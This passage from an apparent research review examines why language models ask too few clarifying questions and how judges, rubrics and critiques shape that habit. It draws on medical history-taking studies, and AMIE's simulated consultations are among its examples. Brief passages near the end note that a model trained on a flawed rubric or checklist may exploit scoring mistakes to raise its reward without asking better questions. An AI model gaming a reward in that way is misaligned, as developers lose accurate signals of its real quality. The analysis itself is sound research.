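Judges can also overvalue questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. Some of its answers violated constraints that participants had stated. When the assistant asked questions, participants were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. These participants had seen the whole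 conversation, so people can misjudge a question even after seeing what follows it.

Developers can also instruct judges to credit questions, as Wang and colleagues did. Their guidelines let annotators assume that the conversation may continue, and note that a clarifying question is sometimes the best reply. For ambiguous requests, annotators should generally prefer the response that addresses the ambiguity. But other rules favor direct answers. Overall helpfulness comes first in the ranking, and the top score is for a response that acts on the request accurately and to the point. Annotators also cannot flag a response for ignoring an ambiguity if it follows a natural reading of the request, so they might well accept "Medium", the size of the nearest jacket.

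Instructions therefore weaken the third premise most when the judge is assessing whether to ask a question at all. They help less when it is choosing among questions, because it still has to work out which answer would matter. A rubric that lists the missing points in advance, as in *When and What to Ask*, leaves the judge less to work out.

### What preference training does to questions

*Grounding Gaps* also tests the fourth premise. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues took 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. For every message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a language model the preceding conversation and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled both versions for three acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions (which seek more detail about something already understood) and acknowledgements such as "I see". Averaged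 across the three acts, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain the act.

To find the source of the gap, they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then with DPO on the UltraFeedback preferences. The table gives the percentage of messages that contain each act in the emotional-support conversations.

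| Act | Human supporters | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 12.1 | 19.1 |

DPO lowered the rate of follow-up questions but not of clarifying questions, which rose slightly, within the margin of error. It had a clearer effect on timing, as the model's placement of each act matched the human supporters' less and less over the course of DPO, which did not happen with fine-tuning.

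A second set of models, based on Llama 7B and trained on human preferences, showed the same pattern. The average rate of the three acts fell by 7.0% after PPO and by 12.1% after DPO, while agreement with the human supporters fell by 39.0% and 42.5%. So preference training changed how these models asked mostly by worsening their timing. The experiment gives little evidence that preference training made clarifying questions rare, because they were already rare before DPO began.

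Training can also make models ask more often if the feedback rewards useful questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about incomplete programming tasks by rewarding questions that were relevant and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's performance on these tasks while asking 41% fewer questions.

### How often current models ask

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, by Zhang and colleagues, has the most detailed recent figures. They started with more than 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant, kept 4,930 that contained everything needed for an answer, and made two vaguer versions of each. The first version removes the goal, so "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The second also removes details,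 leaving "Help me work on this article". On average, the first version keeps 77% of the original information and the second keeps 19%.

The test uses 250 requests in all three versions. The model can ask questions for up to ten turns. A simulated user knows the complete request and reveals a missing fact only if the model asks for it. It answers other questions with something like "I haven't decided yet". The table shows the percentage of each model's first messages that were questions.

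| Model | Goal missing | Goal and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | 82.0 | 85.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, DialogGRPO | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

DialogGRPO is the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose. A stronger model, which can see the missing facts, writes several candidate questions for each point in a conversation. The simulated user answers them, and the process repeats from each new point, producing a map of possible conversations. Each question then gets the reward

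$$R = \alpha \min(n, n_{\max}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_k - \lambda L_k\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of new facts in the reply, capped at $n_{\max}$. The second term averages over $K$ continuations sampled from the map, where $F_k$ is the quality of the final answer and $L_k$ is the number of turns. Training compares each question with the others from the same point and gives more weight to the better ones. The model in training never sees the missing facts.

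This is turn-level critique, but the judges have access to the reply, the missing facts and some likely continuations. When Zhang and colleagues removed the second term, the quality of final answers to the vaguest requests fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on a 0-to-1 scale. The untrained model scored 0.38, so much of the improvement remained without any lookahead. Plain fine-tuning on the best paths through the map also accounted for most of what the model learned about when to ask.

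Not all of the improvement in answer quality came from questions. On complete requests, training raised quality from 0.58 to 0.74, even though the model asked questions on only 5.2% of them. On requests with only the goal missing, quality rose by a similar amount, from 0.49 to 0.64. The rise was clearly larger only for the vaguest requests.

The habit of asking also carried over only partly to other data. On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that many people have typed into a search engine, the trained Qwen model asked 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. GPT-5.4 asked 5.1% of the time.

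Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same dataset. One question was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the models had to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When they simply had to answer, none asked about more than roughly 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

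Chat logs show what happens when assistants don't ask. In *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues analysed logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models. Users corrected or rephrased something in 23% of their messages, compared with 7% in conversations where a person played the assistant. Users also asked for clarification in 6% of their messages, while the AI assistants did so in 2% of theirs. The people playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so this last comparison is weak evidence that the AI assistants ask too little. Their tasks differed from ordinary chats, so neither 2% figure shows how often a good assistant should ask.

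### How good their questions are

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built problems in which they know exactly which facts are missing. In most of these problems, the model picks one unknown quantity per turn, such as a test result or the activity of a gene, and learns its true value. Huang and colleagues can therefore check whether the model has gathered enough information, separately from whether its answer is right.

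The models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, usually recognized that information was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They often stopped asking questions too early, and telling them how many facts were missing helped only slightly. When Huang and colleagues supplied all the missing facts in the logic problems, the models answered correctly, so their weakness there was in gathering information.

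Models that asked a poor first question but kept looking for relevant facts gathered enough information almost as often as models that started well. A turn-level judge who sees only the first question can't tell whether the model will recover. But on medical problems where one finding determines what to check next, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually got all the information it needed.

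Some agents ask too much. *LHAW* (2026) studies agents that work on long tasks with incomplete instructions and can question a simulated user. An AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. Gemini models asked too little in 31% of the runs in which they asked anything. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one. In Zhang and colleagues' test, by contrast, a combined question earns credit for every fact it brings out, so training on the two benchmarks would teach opposite habits.

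*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and widely discussed study, split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Accuracy dropped by 39%, according to Zhang and colleagues. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and it measured how well a model handles information that arrives in pieces more than whether the model asks for it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and reduces it by having a second model rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. The newer benchmarks withhold the missing facts until the model asks for them, so they show when a model fails to ask.

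### Other reasons models may ask too little

Even if all four premises are true, the shortage of questions may have other causes, such as the text that models learn from before any preference training. In *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to follow instructions even without training to do so, probably because their training text includes so many how-to articles. The example conversations used for fine-tuning may add to the shortage. In UltraChat, the set used to fine-tune Mistral, only 11.8% of samples contained any question from the assistant. Both explanations fit the finding that clarifying questions were rare before DPO.

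Product choices are another possible explanation. Companies give their assistants hidden instructions, and Shaikh and colleagues couldn't see Bing Chat's. A single instruction made Qwen ask far more often, so a developer who wanted more questions could easily get them. But many of the extra questions were about requests that were already complete, which may be enough reason for a developer to leave the instruction out.

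These explanations make it doubtful that history-only feedback is the main cause of the shortage of questions. It could still prolong the shortage, because when a judge accepts a plausible guess, the feedback doesn't train the model to ask instead. To measure this effect, researchers would have to vary only what the judge sees, as Zhang, Knox and Choi do when they compare preferences based on one turn with preferences that take the next turn into account.

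## What studies of medical history-taking show about scoring single questions

For decades, medical schools have scored the questions students ask when they take a patient's history. To take a history, a doctor asks a patient about symptoms, past illnesses and circumstances, choosing what to ask and when to stop. In an exam, the patient is usually an actor with a scripted case. The examiners know the right diagnosis, so researchers can check whether students whose questions score higher are more likely to diagnose the case correctly.

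### How doctors choose their questions

Doctors usually start interpreting a case before they have collected all the facts. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978), in *Medical Problem Solving*, watched experienced physicians interview actors playing patients. The physicians formed a few possible diagnoses within minutes and used later questions to test them. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) found that in 78% of 119 primary-care visits, clinicians thought of the correct diagnosis from the patient's main complaint alone, and in another 16% they thought of it during the rest of the interview.

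Suppose a patient complains of chest pain. A doctor who suspects pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, asks whether the pain eases when the patient leans forward. A doctor who suspects angina, which comes from poor blood supply to the heart muscle, asks whether climbing stairs brings it on. Each question is useful because of the diagnoses the doctor has in mind, and a judge who reads only the transcript has to guess what those are. To avoid guessing, Nendaz, Gut and colleagues (2006), in *Beyond Clinical Experience*, played each recorded interview back to the person who conducted it and asked what the questions were for.

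Choosing questions is also harder than interpreting the answers. *Teaching Diagnostic Skills* (Nendaz, Raetzo and colleagues, 2000) compared cases that gave all the facts with cases that gave only the main complaint, so the reader had to ask for the rest. Diagnoses were more accurate when all the facts were given. In *Details acquired from medical history and patients' experience of empathy* (Ohm, Vogel and colleagues, 2013), 30 students near graduation each interviewed five actors. The students asked about only 56% of the 123 facts that mattered for the diagnoses.

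### Checklists and overall ratings

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move through a series of timed stations, many of them with an actor as the patient. Google used a similar set-up to compare AMIE, its diagnostic chatbot, with physicians. Examiners can score an interview with a checklist, which gives credit for each listed item the student asks about, such as whether the pain spreads to the arm. They can also give the interview an overall rating. A checklist resembles turn-level critique by a judge with privileged information, because its writers know the case.

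*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared checklist scores with overall ratings. Fourteen medical students, 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 family physicians each conducted two 15-minute interviews. The family physicians received the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores. Everyone also gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end. Accuracy rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them.

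Experienced physicians probably lost checklist points because they skipped questions whose answers would not have changed their minds. Each item on a checklist earns the same credit whatever the patient has already said. This explanation fits the accuracy figures, as the physicians did about as well as the others while covering fewer of the listed items. But the physicians' higher overall ratings did not come with significantly better diagnoses, which weakens the case for such ratings because the examiners may partly have rewarded an experienced manner.

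If experts ask questions in a different order, a better score could perhaps use that order. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, therefore went back to videotapes of the interviews and labelled each utterance by type, such as question, summary or expression of empathy. Questions made up 76% of students' utterances and 67% of physicians'. The order of utterances seemed to differ with experience, but only the use of summaries differed significantly. The labels recorded the type of each utterance but not its content, so asking about leaning forward counted the same as asking about the patient's job.

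Experts who judge interviews by their own criteria consider more than the wording of the questions. In *Observable phenomena that reveal medical students' clinical reasoning ability during expert assessment* (2017), Haring, Cools and colleagues asked six physicians to think aloud while watching 12 recorded interviews by students. Their criteria included how the patient responded, how the conversation flowed and how efficiently the student gathered facts. A history-only judge has none of this information about the question it is judging.

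### What makes a checklist work

The 1999 result is based on 42 people and two psychiatric cases. Wood and Pugh (2019) looked for the same pattern at 27 stations of an exam for internal medicine residents in their first four years. At 13 stations, checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with training. Only one station had ratings that rose while checklist scores did not. Checklists can therefore track progress during training, but the study included no long-practicing physicians, the group that lost points in 1999.

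A checklist's contents seem to matter more than the choice between a checklist and a rating. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) started with six cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians picked the items that help distinguish between the competing diagnoses. The researchers then scored 155 final-year students on both the full and the shortened lists.

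The actors filled in the short checklists more accurately than the longer ones (0.84 against 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The short lists' scores were also more consistent, with a reliability of 0.92 against 0.80, and their items better distinguished strong students from weak ones. An estimate of how well the scores would generalize was only slightly higher for the short lists, at 0.53 against 0.50.

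Suppose 8 of the 20 items on a checklist help distinguish between the diagnoses, and a shorter list keeps only those 8. A doctor who asks about those 8 and 2 others scores 50% on the full list and 100% on the short one. A student who asks about 14 items, but only 4 of the important ones, scores 70% and 50%. The short list reverses their order because it counts only questions whose answers could change the diagnosis, which are also the questions with a positive value of information. The results of Yudkowsky and colleagues concern how well the scores work as measurements and don't show whether students with higher scores made better diagnoses.

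Scoring students against even a well-chosen list of questions can reward asking about everything, unless the scoring also counts unnecessary questions. In *Using Virtual Patients to Explore the Clinical Reasoning Skills of Medical Students*, Plackett, Kassianos and colleagues (2021) let students choose from 70 questions and examinations, of which experts considered 29 essential, 10 relevant and 31 irrelevant. They measured the share of essential items each student chose, and the share of the student's choices that were essential or relevant. A student who chose all 70 would score 100% on the first measure but 56% on the second.

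Examiners can also give some items more weight than others. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, took the results of a final-year exam with 13 stations and replaced the experts' weights with a simpler scheme. This changed the decision about whether a student had met the standard for only eight students, or 3%, although that was around 30% of those near the pass mark. An exam total combines well over a hundred items, so an error in one weight rarely matters. Such an error matters more in a training reward for single questions. If the reward gives too much credit for asking about family history, it will train the model to ask about it whether or not it is relevant to the case.

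### What goes with a correct diagnosis

In the 2006 study by Nendaz and colleagues, six experienced internists, six residents and six senior students each interviewed and examined a patient actor in the same seven cases. The experienced doctors were clearly more accurate, unlike in the study by Hodges and colleagues.

| | Internists | Residents | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 81% | 45% | 36% |
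| Minutes per case | 15.2 | 19.0 | 21.4 |
| Different facts collected | 61 | 77 | 73 |
| Average relevance of those facts (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Key questions asked | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Facts collected before first considering the final diagnosis | 9.8 | 24 | 23 |

The internists took less time and collected facts with higher relevance scores. Their higher scores are partly due to how relevance was defined, because a fact's score was the share of experts who made the correct diagnosis who had collected that fact.

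After adjusting for experience, Nendaz and colleagues found that each additional key question multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.19, which would raise a 45% chance of being right to about 49%. Each additional key diagnosis considered multiplied the odds by 2.22, which would raise 45% to about 64%. Considering the correct diagnosis within the first ten questions multiplied the odds by 24, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 2.7 to 223). When the researchers put all these features into one model, the number of key diagnoses remained a significant predictor but the number of key questions did not.

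So the ideas behind the questions predicted success better than the questions themselves. Some of this is unavoidable, since a doctor who never thinks of a disease can't diagnose it. The study also can't separate good questioning from medical knowledge, because someone who knows a disease well will both think of it early and recognize it in the answers.

Hasnain and colleagues (2001) had earlier linked better diagnoses by students to detailed questions about the main complaint and frequent summaries. In the study by Nendaz and colleagues, summarizing no longer predicted accuracy after adjustment for experience, so it may be more a sign of skill than a cause of it.

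A much larger set of interviews allows a more direct check on labels for single questions. For *Developing and Validating a Coding Scheme for Clinical Reasoning in History Taking*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,030 interviews in which 210 second-year students questioned patients played by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They sorted the students' utterances into 12 kinds. For the last case, a patient with pericarditis, they compared how often each student used each kind with the student's checklist score and diagnosis. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

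| Kind of question | With checklist score | With correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Details of one symptom | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Routine items, such as past illnesses | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Related symptoms that could confirm or rule out a diagnosis | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Only the last kind correlated significantly with the diagnosis, and a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the differences between students. A model trained on the checklist score would learn to ask for more details of each symptom, though there is no sign that this helps. The two coders agreed almost perfectly in their checks, so careless labelling doesn't explain the weak link to diagnosis. However, these students were beginners and might have asked good questions without knowing how to interpret the answers.

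### Whether feedback improves later interviews

*Teaching history taking to medical students* (Keifenheim, Teufel and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 23 studies of history-taking courses, 22 of which found improvements. But many of the studies had no control group or relied on students' opinions of their own progress. To compare kinds of feedback, we need trials in which students practise in the same way and only the feedback differs.

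The evidence is thinnest for feedback on individual questions. *It kinda helped us to be there* describes software that scores questions as psychiatry students choose them. One student said that after losing marks, "you will pick a better question". The study collected students' opinions and didn't measure whether their later questions improved.

Shikino, Tsukamoto and colleagues (2023) come closer to a test in *Do clinical interview transcripts generated by speech recognition software improve clinical reasoning*. They randomly assigned 39 students to feedback with a written transcript of their interview and 40 to feedback with an audio recording. In both groups, teachers went through each interview from the beginning and stopped at key points to comment. A week later, with a new case, the share of students who made the right diagnosis had risen from 51% to 90% in the transcript group and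 from 58% to 68% in the recording group.

This suggests that comments work better when the student can see the exchange they refer to. But both groups received comments on particular exchanges, so the trial doesn't show how much more such comments help than a general verdict alone. Some of the gain may also come from medical knowledge. Some new cases were closely related to the old ones, such as a cluster headache case after a migraine case, and the teachers' script covered diseases similar to the one the student had suspected.

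Two trials isolate the effect of feedback on whole interviews, because both groups in each trial practised on the same AI-played patients. In *Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students*, Brügge, Ricchizzi and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 24 students to practise with or without written ChatGPT feedback after each interview, and analysed the 21 whose data had been saved properly. By the fourth case, the feedback group scored 3.60 on a five-point scale and the control group 3.02. The gains were in creating context and in checking and summarizing information. The students' ability to focus their questions did not improve significantly, even though the feedback explicitly assessed it. The raters used the same eight criteria as the feedback, which probably made the overall gain look larger than it would on another test.

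Borg, Schiött and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance*, found a similar pattern among 115 students, whom they assigned by hospital site instead of at random. The patient was a talking robot head, and one group received about a page of AI-written feedback after each of five interviews. In a later exam with an actor, the feedback group scored 7.4 out of 10 and the other group 6.7. The feedback group's general history-taking improved, but its questions about the specific illness and its diagnosis and treatment plans did not improve significantly. The exam gave only 1.5 points to the specific questions and 1 point to diagnosis and treatment, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

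Other recent trials compare AI practice with ordinary teaching, which mixes the effect of feedback with that of extra practice:

- Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Medical Large Language Model-Based System Improves History-Taking Performance Among Medical Students*, randomly assigned 50 trainees to an AI patient with automatic scoring or to role-play. The AI group organized their interviews better, but did not differ significantly in completeness or clinical reasoning. They had practised on about twice as many cases, and the examiner knew who was in which group.
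- He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking*, compared 40 volunteers with 40 similar students who had only the usual teaching. The volunteers practised with an AI patient and received feedback on the items they had missed. They scored about 4 points higher out of 100 in the final exam.
- Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, randomly assigned 50 students to normal teaching with or without three months of access to an AI patient. Communication scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

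Making students think about the diagnosis during the interview did not clearly make them more selective either. Plackett and colleagues gave one group of students three practice cases in which they repeatedly revised their list of possible diagnoses and got feedback at the end. A month later, 27% of this group covered the essential questions well but also asked many irrelevant ones, compared with 9% of the students without the practice. Similar shares of both groups covered the essential questions well and asked few irrelevant ones. The comparison includes only 148 of the 264 students who joined the trial.

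Telling students only the correct diagnosis is the closest equivalent to an outcome reward. Chamberland, Setrakian and colleagues (2019), in *Does providing the correct diagnosis as feedback after self-explanation improve medical students*, had 94 students work through four written cases of jaundice. One group was told the correct diagnosis after each case, a second was told all the diagnoses after the fourth case, and a third was not told them. A week later, the first two groups scored 91% and 90% on new cases of the same diseases, and the third scored 82%. On cases of different diseases, the groups did not differ significantly. The written cases supplied all the facts, so the study did not test whether such feedback improves the questions students ask.

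### What carries over to language models

The findings about scoring apply to language models better than the findings about learning do. A checklist that overvalues routine questions does so whether a person or a model asks them, and a training reward built on that checklist would have the same fault. How much feedback improves a learner's questions depends more on the learner.

Students often don't know enough medicine to think of a good question. In the study by He and colleagues, those who already interviewed well seemed to gain most from the AI practice, perhaps because they knew enough to act on the feedback. Language models have read far more medicine than any student, so their difficulty may lie more in the habit of asking. Some models that stopped asking too early in logic problems could solve the problems once they had the missing facts. If the same is true in medicine, feedback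 on questions could help models more than it helps students, but trials with students can't show this.

Models also get far more practice than students. A student in the trial by Borg and colleagues received five pages of feedback, while a model can go through thousands of interviews. Repetition helps with hindsight feedback, because lucky and unlucky replies average out, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the scoring and gives the model many chances to exploit one. Students exploit scoring mistakes too. Chen and colleagues note that students can earn high checklist scores by memorizing the items.

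A student can also ask a teacher why a question was poor. The teacher might explain that the patient's earlier answers had already ruled out the disease being checked for, or that both likely diseases would have produced the same answer. Either reason applies to many other cases. A minus mark shows only that this question, at this point, was worse than the alternatives, so the model would need many such marks to learn the general rule. A written critique can state the rule directly, but the explanation is lost if training turns the critique into a number.

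## Training on written critiques and rubrics for single questions

Training can use the explanation in a written critique if the model redoes its conversation in response. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google did this for AMIE, the chatbot it compared with physicians. Other developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge applies to each question, and train on the judge's preferences or scores. A rubric makes thousands of questions easy to score, but a model may learn to raise its score without asking more useful questions.

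### How Google trained AMIE

AMIE started as PaLM 2, one of Google's language models at the time. The first round of fine-tuning used existing material, such as medical exam questions and 89,027 transcripts of real consultations. The transcripts missed many diseases and contained slang, interruptions and unclear references, so Tu and colleagues had AMIE produce its own consultations for the later rounds. Each later round went as follows:

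1. AMIE writes a patient. For a given disease, it turns web passages about typical patients, symptoms and treatments into a case description with a diagnosis.
2. AMIE acts out a consultation. As the patient, it knows the case description and answers honestly. As the doctor, it knows nothing about the patient and may ask at most two questions per message. As the moderator, it decides when the conversation has ended.
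3. AMIE plays a critic, who knows the true diagnosis and comments on the doctor's messages.
4. The doctor interviews the same patient again from the beginning, with the comments and the earlier conversation at hand. Critique and revision happen twice.
5. Training picks about three of the doctor's messages at random from each conversation, and adjusts the model to predict each one from the conversation before it. It does the same with the patient's messages.

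One round covered 5,230 conditions and produced 11,686 conversations. The critic checked four things:

- The doctor responds to the patient's latest message concisely, with empathy and professionalism.
- The doctor asks only one or two questions at a time, and never for facts the patient has already given.
- The messages are accurate, sound natural, keep the patient engaged and don't reveal that the doctor is an AI.
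- The doctor asks enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses, then asks targeted questions that lead to the true one, and offers the right treatment.

Only the criteria about repetition and about reaching the diagnosis concern the choice of questions. A judge can spot repetition from the conversation history alone, but needs privileged information to tell whether the questions lead to the true diagnosis.

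The model learns to write on its first attempt what the doctor wrote after two rounds of advice, and the fine-tuning data never includes the critique. Because training picks messages at random, the model also copies weak questions in a revised conversation as readily as good ones.

Because the critic knows the diagnosis, its advice may also teach the model to pick a disease at random and test for it. Suppose one in ten simulated patients with chest pain has pericarditis. When a patient has it, the critic tells the doctor to check for it, so in the next attempt the doctor opens by asking whether the pain eases when the patient leans forward. But at the start of a conversation, the model in training can't tell which patients with chest pain have pericarditis. If critics gave such advice for every disease, the model would learn to open with the pericarditis question one time in ten and with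 the angina question about as often as patients have angina. Broader questions that separate several diseases might rarely come up, because a critic who knows the diagnosis doesn't need them. AMIE's critic also encourages the doctor to consider at least two diagnoses, which should reduce this problem.

### What the critic contributed

Tu and colleagues compared simulated conversations from before and after the critique. AMIE was again the judge, using four scales from a British exam for physicians, and it more often rated the revised version higher. Its ratings agreed with those of specialists about as well as specialists agreed with each other. Even so, the same model wrote, criticized, revised and judged the conversations.

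Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians by having both interview actors by text chat about 149 cases. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 28 of 32 scales. To find out why, the researchers had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' conversations as well as its own. It was about equally accurate with both, and more accurate than the physicians. AMIE's questions therefore brought out about as much useful information as the physicians' questions, and its advantage lay mainly in interpreting the answers. By cutting the conversations short at various points, the researchers also found that accuracy levelled off within ten turns for both AMIE and the physicians.

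The critic may still have improved AMIE's questions, because AMIE might have asked worse ones without it. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the model on equal numbers of simulated conversations, with a critic advising the doctor for only one copy. The doctor without a critic should also get two further attempts with each patient, since remembering an earlier interview probably helps even without advice. Both copies would then interview the same new patients, and a separate model would diagnose the patients from the transcripts. The paper's main text contains no such comparison. Tu and colleagues do say that the improvement was limited by their own ability to describe a good dialogue in the critic's instructions, the critic's ability to give effective feedback, and AMIE's ability to act on it.

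Google has since extended AMIE several times. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) covers treatment decisions over several visits, where AMIE did at least as well as primary care physicians. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on AMIE's use with real patients in a clinic. For that version, the developers combined simulated conversations with extensive feedback from clinicians.

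In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE scored 86% on history-taking rubrics written for each case, and physicians scored 78% in conversations of similar length. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for physicians. The 2024 study had found AMIE and physicians about equal at history-taking. However, rubric scores can share the faults of exam checklists, and too much else had changed since 2024 to credit the critic with the improvement.

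### Critique that leaves the model unchanged

A system can also use critique while answering, without training on it. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a single model plays a panel of five doctors with different roles, who debate at each step whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. The debate can stop a poor question before the patient sees it, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model wouldn't ask better questions without the panel.

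The panel has to debate in every consultation, which takes extra computation, but developers can replace the underlying model without retraining anything. The panel also has to work before the diagnosis is known, whereas a critic can be given it during training. Good results from such a panel show that debate can improve a question during a consultation, but not that a model could learn to ask the better question without the panel. Developers could test that by fine-tuning a model on the panel's final choices.

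AMIE uses critique both in training and when replying. Before each reply, the 2024 version listed likely diagnoses and missing facts, drafted a message and then revised it. Its results in comparisons with physicians therefore reflect these steps as well as its training.

### Six qualities of a good clinical question

Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, come closer to isolating the effect of feedback on questions. Their method, ALFA, breaks the quality of a clinical question into six attributes and trains on each. They took 4,463 follow-up questions from a medical forum on Reddit and had a large Llama model rewrite each one to be better or worse on one attribute without changing the others. For example, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is more focused than "Has anyone in your family been sick?" GPT-4o then checked whether each rewrite had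 changed the attribute as intended. The researchers used the pairs that passed as preference data to train two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The table shows how far a judge can assess each attribute from the history alone. The last column gives the smaller model's diagnostic accuracy after training without that attribute. With all six attributes, its accuracy was 87.8%.

| Attribute | A good question | Can a history-only judge assess it? | Accuracy without it |
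|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | has one plain meaning | Yes | 85.1% |
| Focus | targets one specific gap | Yes | 84.4% |
| Answerability | suits what the patient knows | Mostly, by guessing what the patient knows | 84.1% |
| Medical accuracy | fits medical knowledge | Yes, with medical training | 84.1% |
| Diagnostic relevance | helps narrow down the diagnosis | Only by estimating what the answer would change | 84.4% |
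| Avoiding bias | doesn't steer the patient towards a diagnosis | Yes | 81.8% |

Relevance is the attribute closest to the value of information, and it was easier to damage than to improve. GPT-4o rated the worsened question less relevant than the original in 91% of pairs, but rated the improved question more relevant in only 73%. The Llama model that rewrote the questions was given only the patient's post and the original question, while GPT-4o was also given how the case turned out. Removing the pairs that failed GPT-4o's check, across all attributes, raised accuracy by about 2 points. The extra information may have contributed to that gain, although a judge without it would probably have found many of the same faults.

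Li, Mun and colleagues tested the questions with a simulated patient on 302 multiple-choice cases. The trained model only wrote the questions. A fixed model decided when to stop asking and chose the answer, so differences in accuracy came from what the trained model asked.

| Training | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the human questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
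| Preferences for generally "better" questions | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Preferences for the six attributes (ALFA) | 87.8% | 88.1% |

ALFA reduced the larger model's errors by 56.6% compared with no extra training. Most of that reduction came from copying human questions, and ALFA added only 3 points beyond that, or about nine cases. For the smaller model, it added nearly 9 points. The fixed model's accuracy was 86.8% even with all the available information, so ALFA had reached the limit of what this test can measure.

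### Rubric scores as rewards

*SpeakRL* uses a simple form of history-only feedback. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gives each question 1 or 0 for qualities such as relevance and whether it moves the task forward. A message without a question gets 0. The model also gets a reward for formatting its reasoning and question correctly.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to help simulated users book hotels, trains and restaurants. Its success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1% on the same tasks. Training with DPO, which used no scores for question quality, reached 45.7%. Each DPO training pair contrasted a successful conversation that included clarifying questions with a failed one without them. So most of the gain may come from learning to ask clarifying questions at all, and little from the rubric's criteria for a good question.

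In *When and What to Ask*, the judge's list of missing points is privileged information. One request reads "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The list includes the patient's age, diabetes and high blood pressure, the sudden onset of the pain and the details of the ECG. Before the final turn, each message earns

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if it gives an answer,}\\ -0.8 & \text{if it asks about nothing on the list,}\\ 0.8 & \text{if it asks about part of the list,}\\ 1 & \text{if it asks about the whole list.}\end{cases}$$

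On the final turn, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and another question scores −2. The judge scores each question before the user replies, so the user's knowledge doesn't affect the score.

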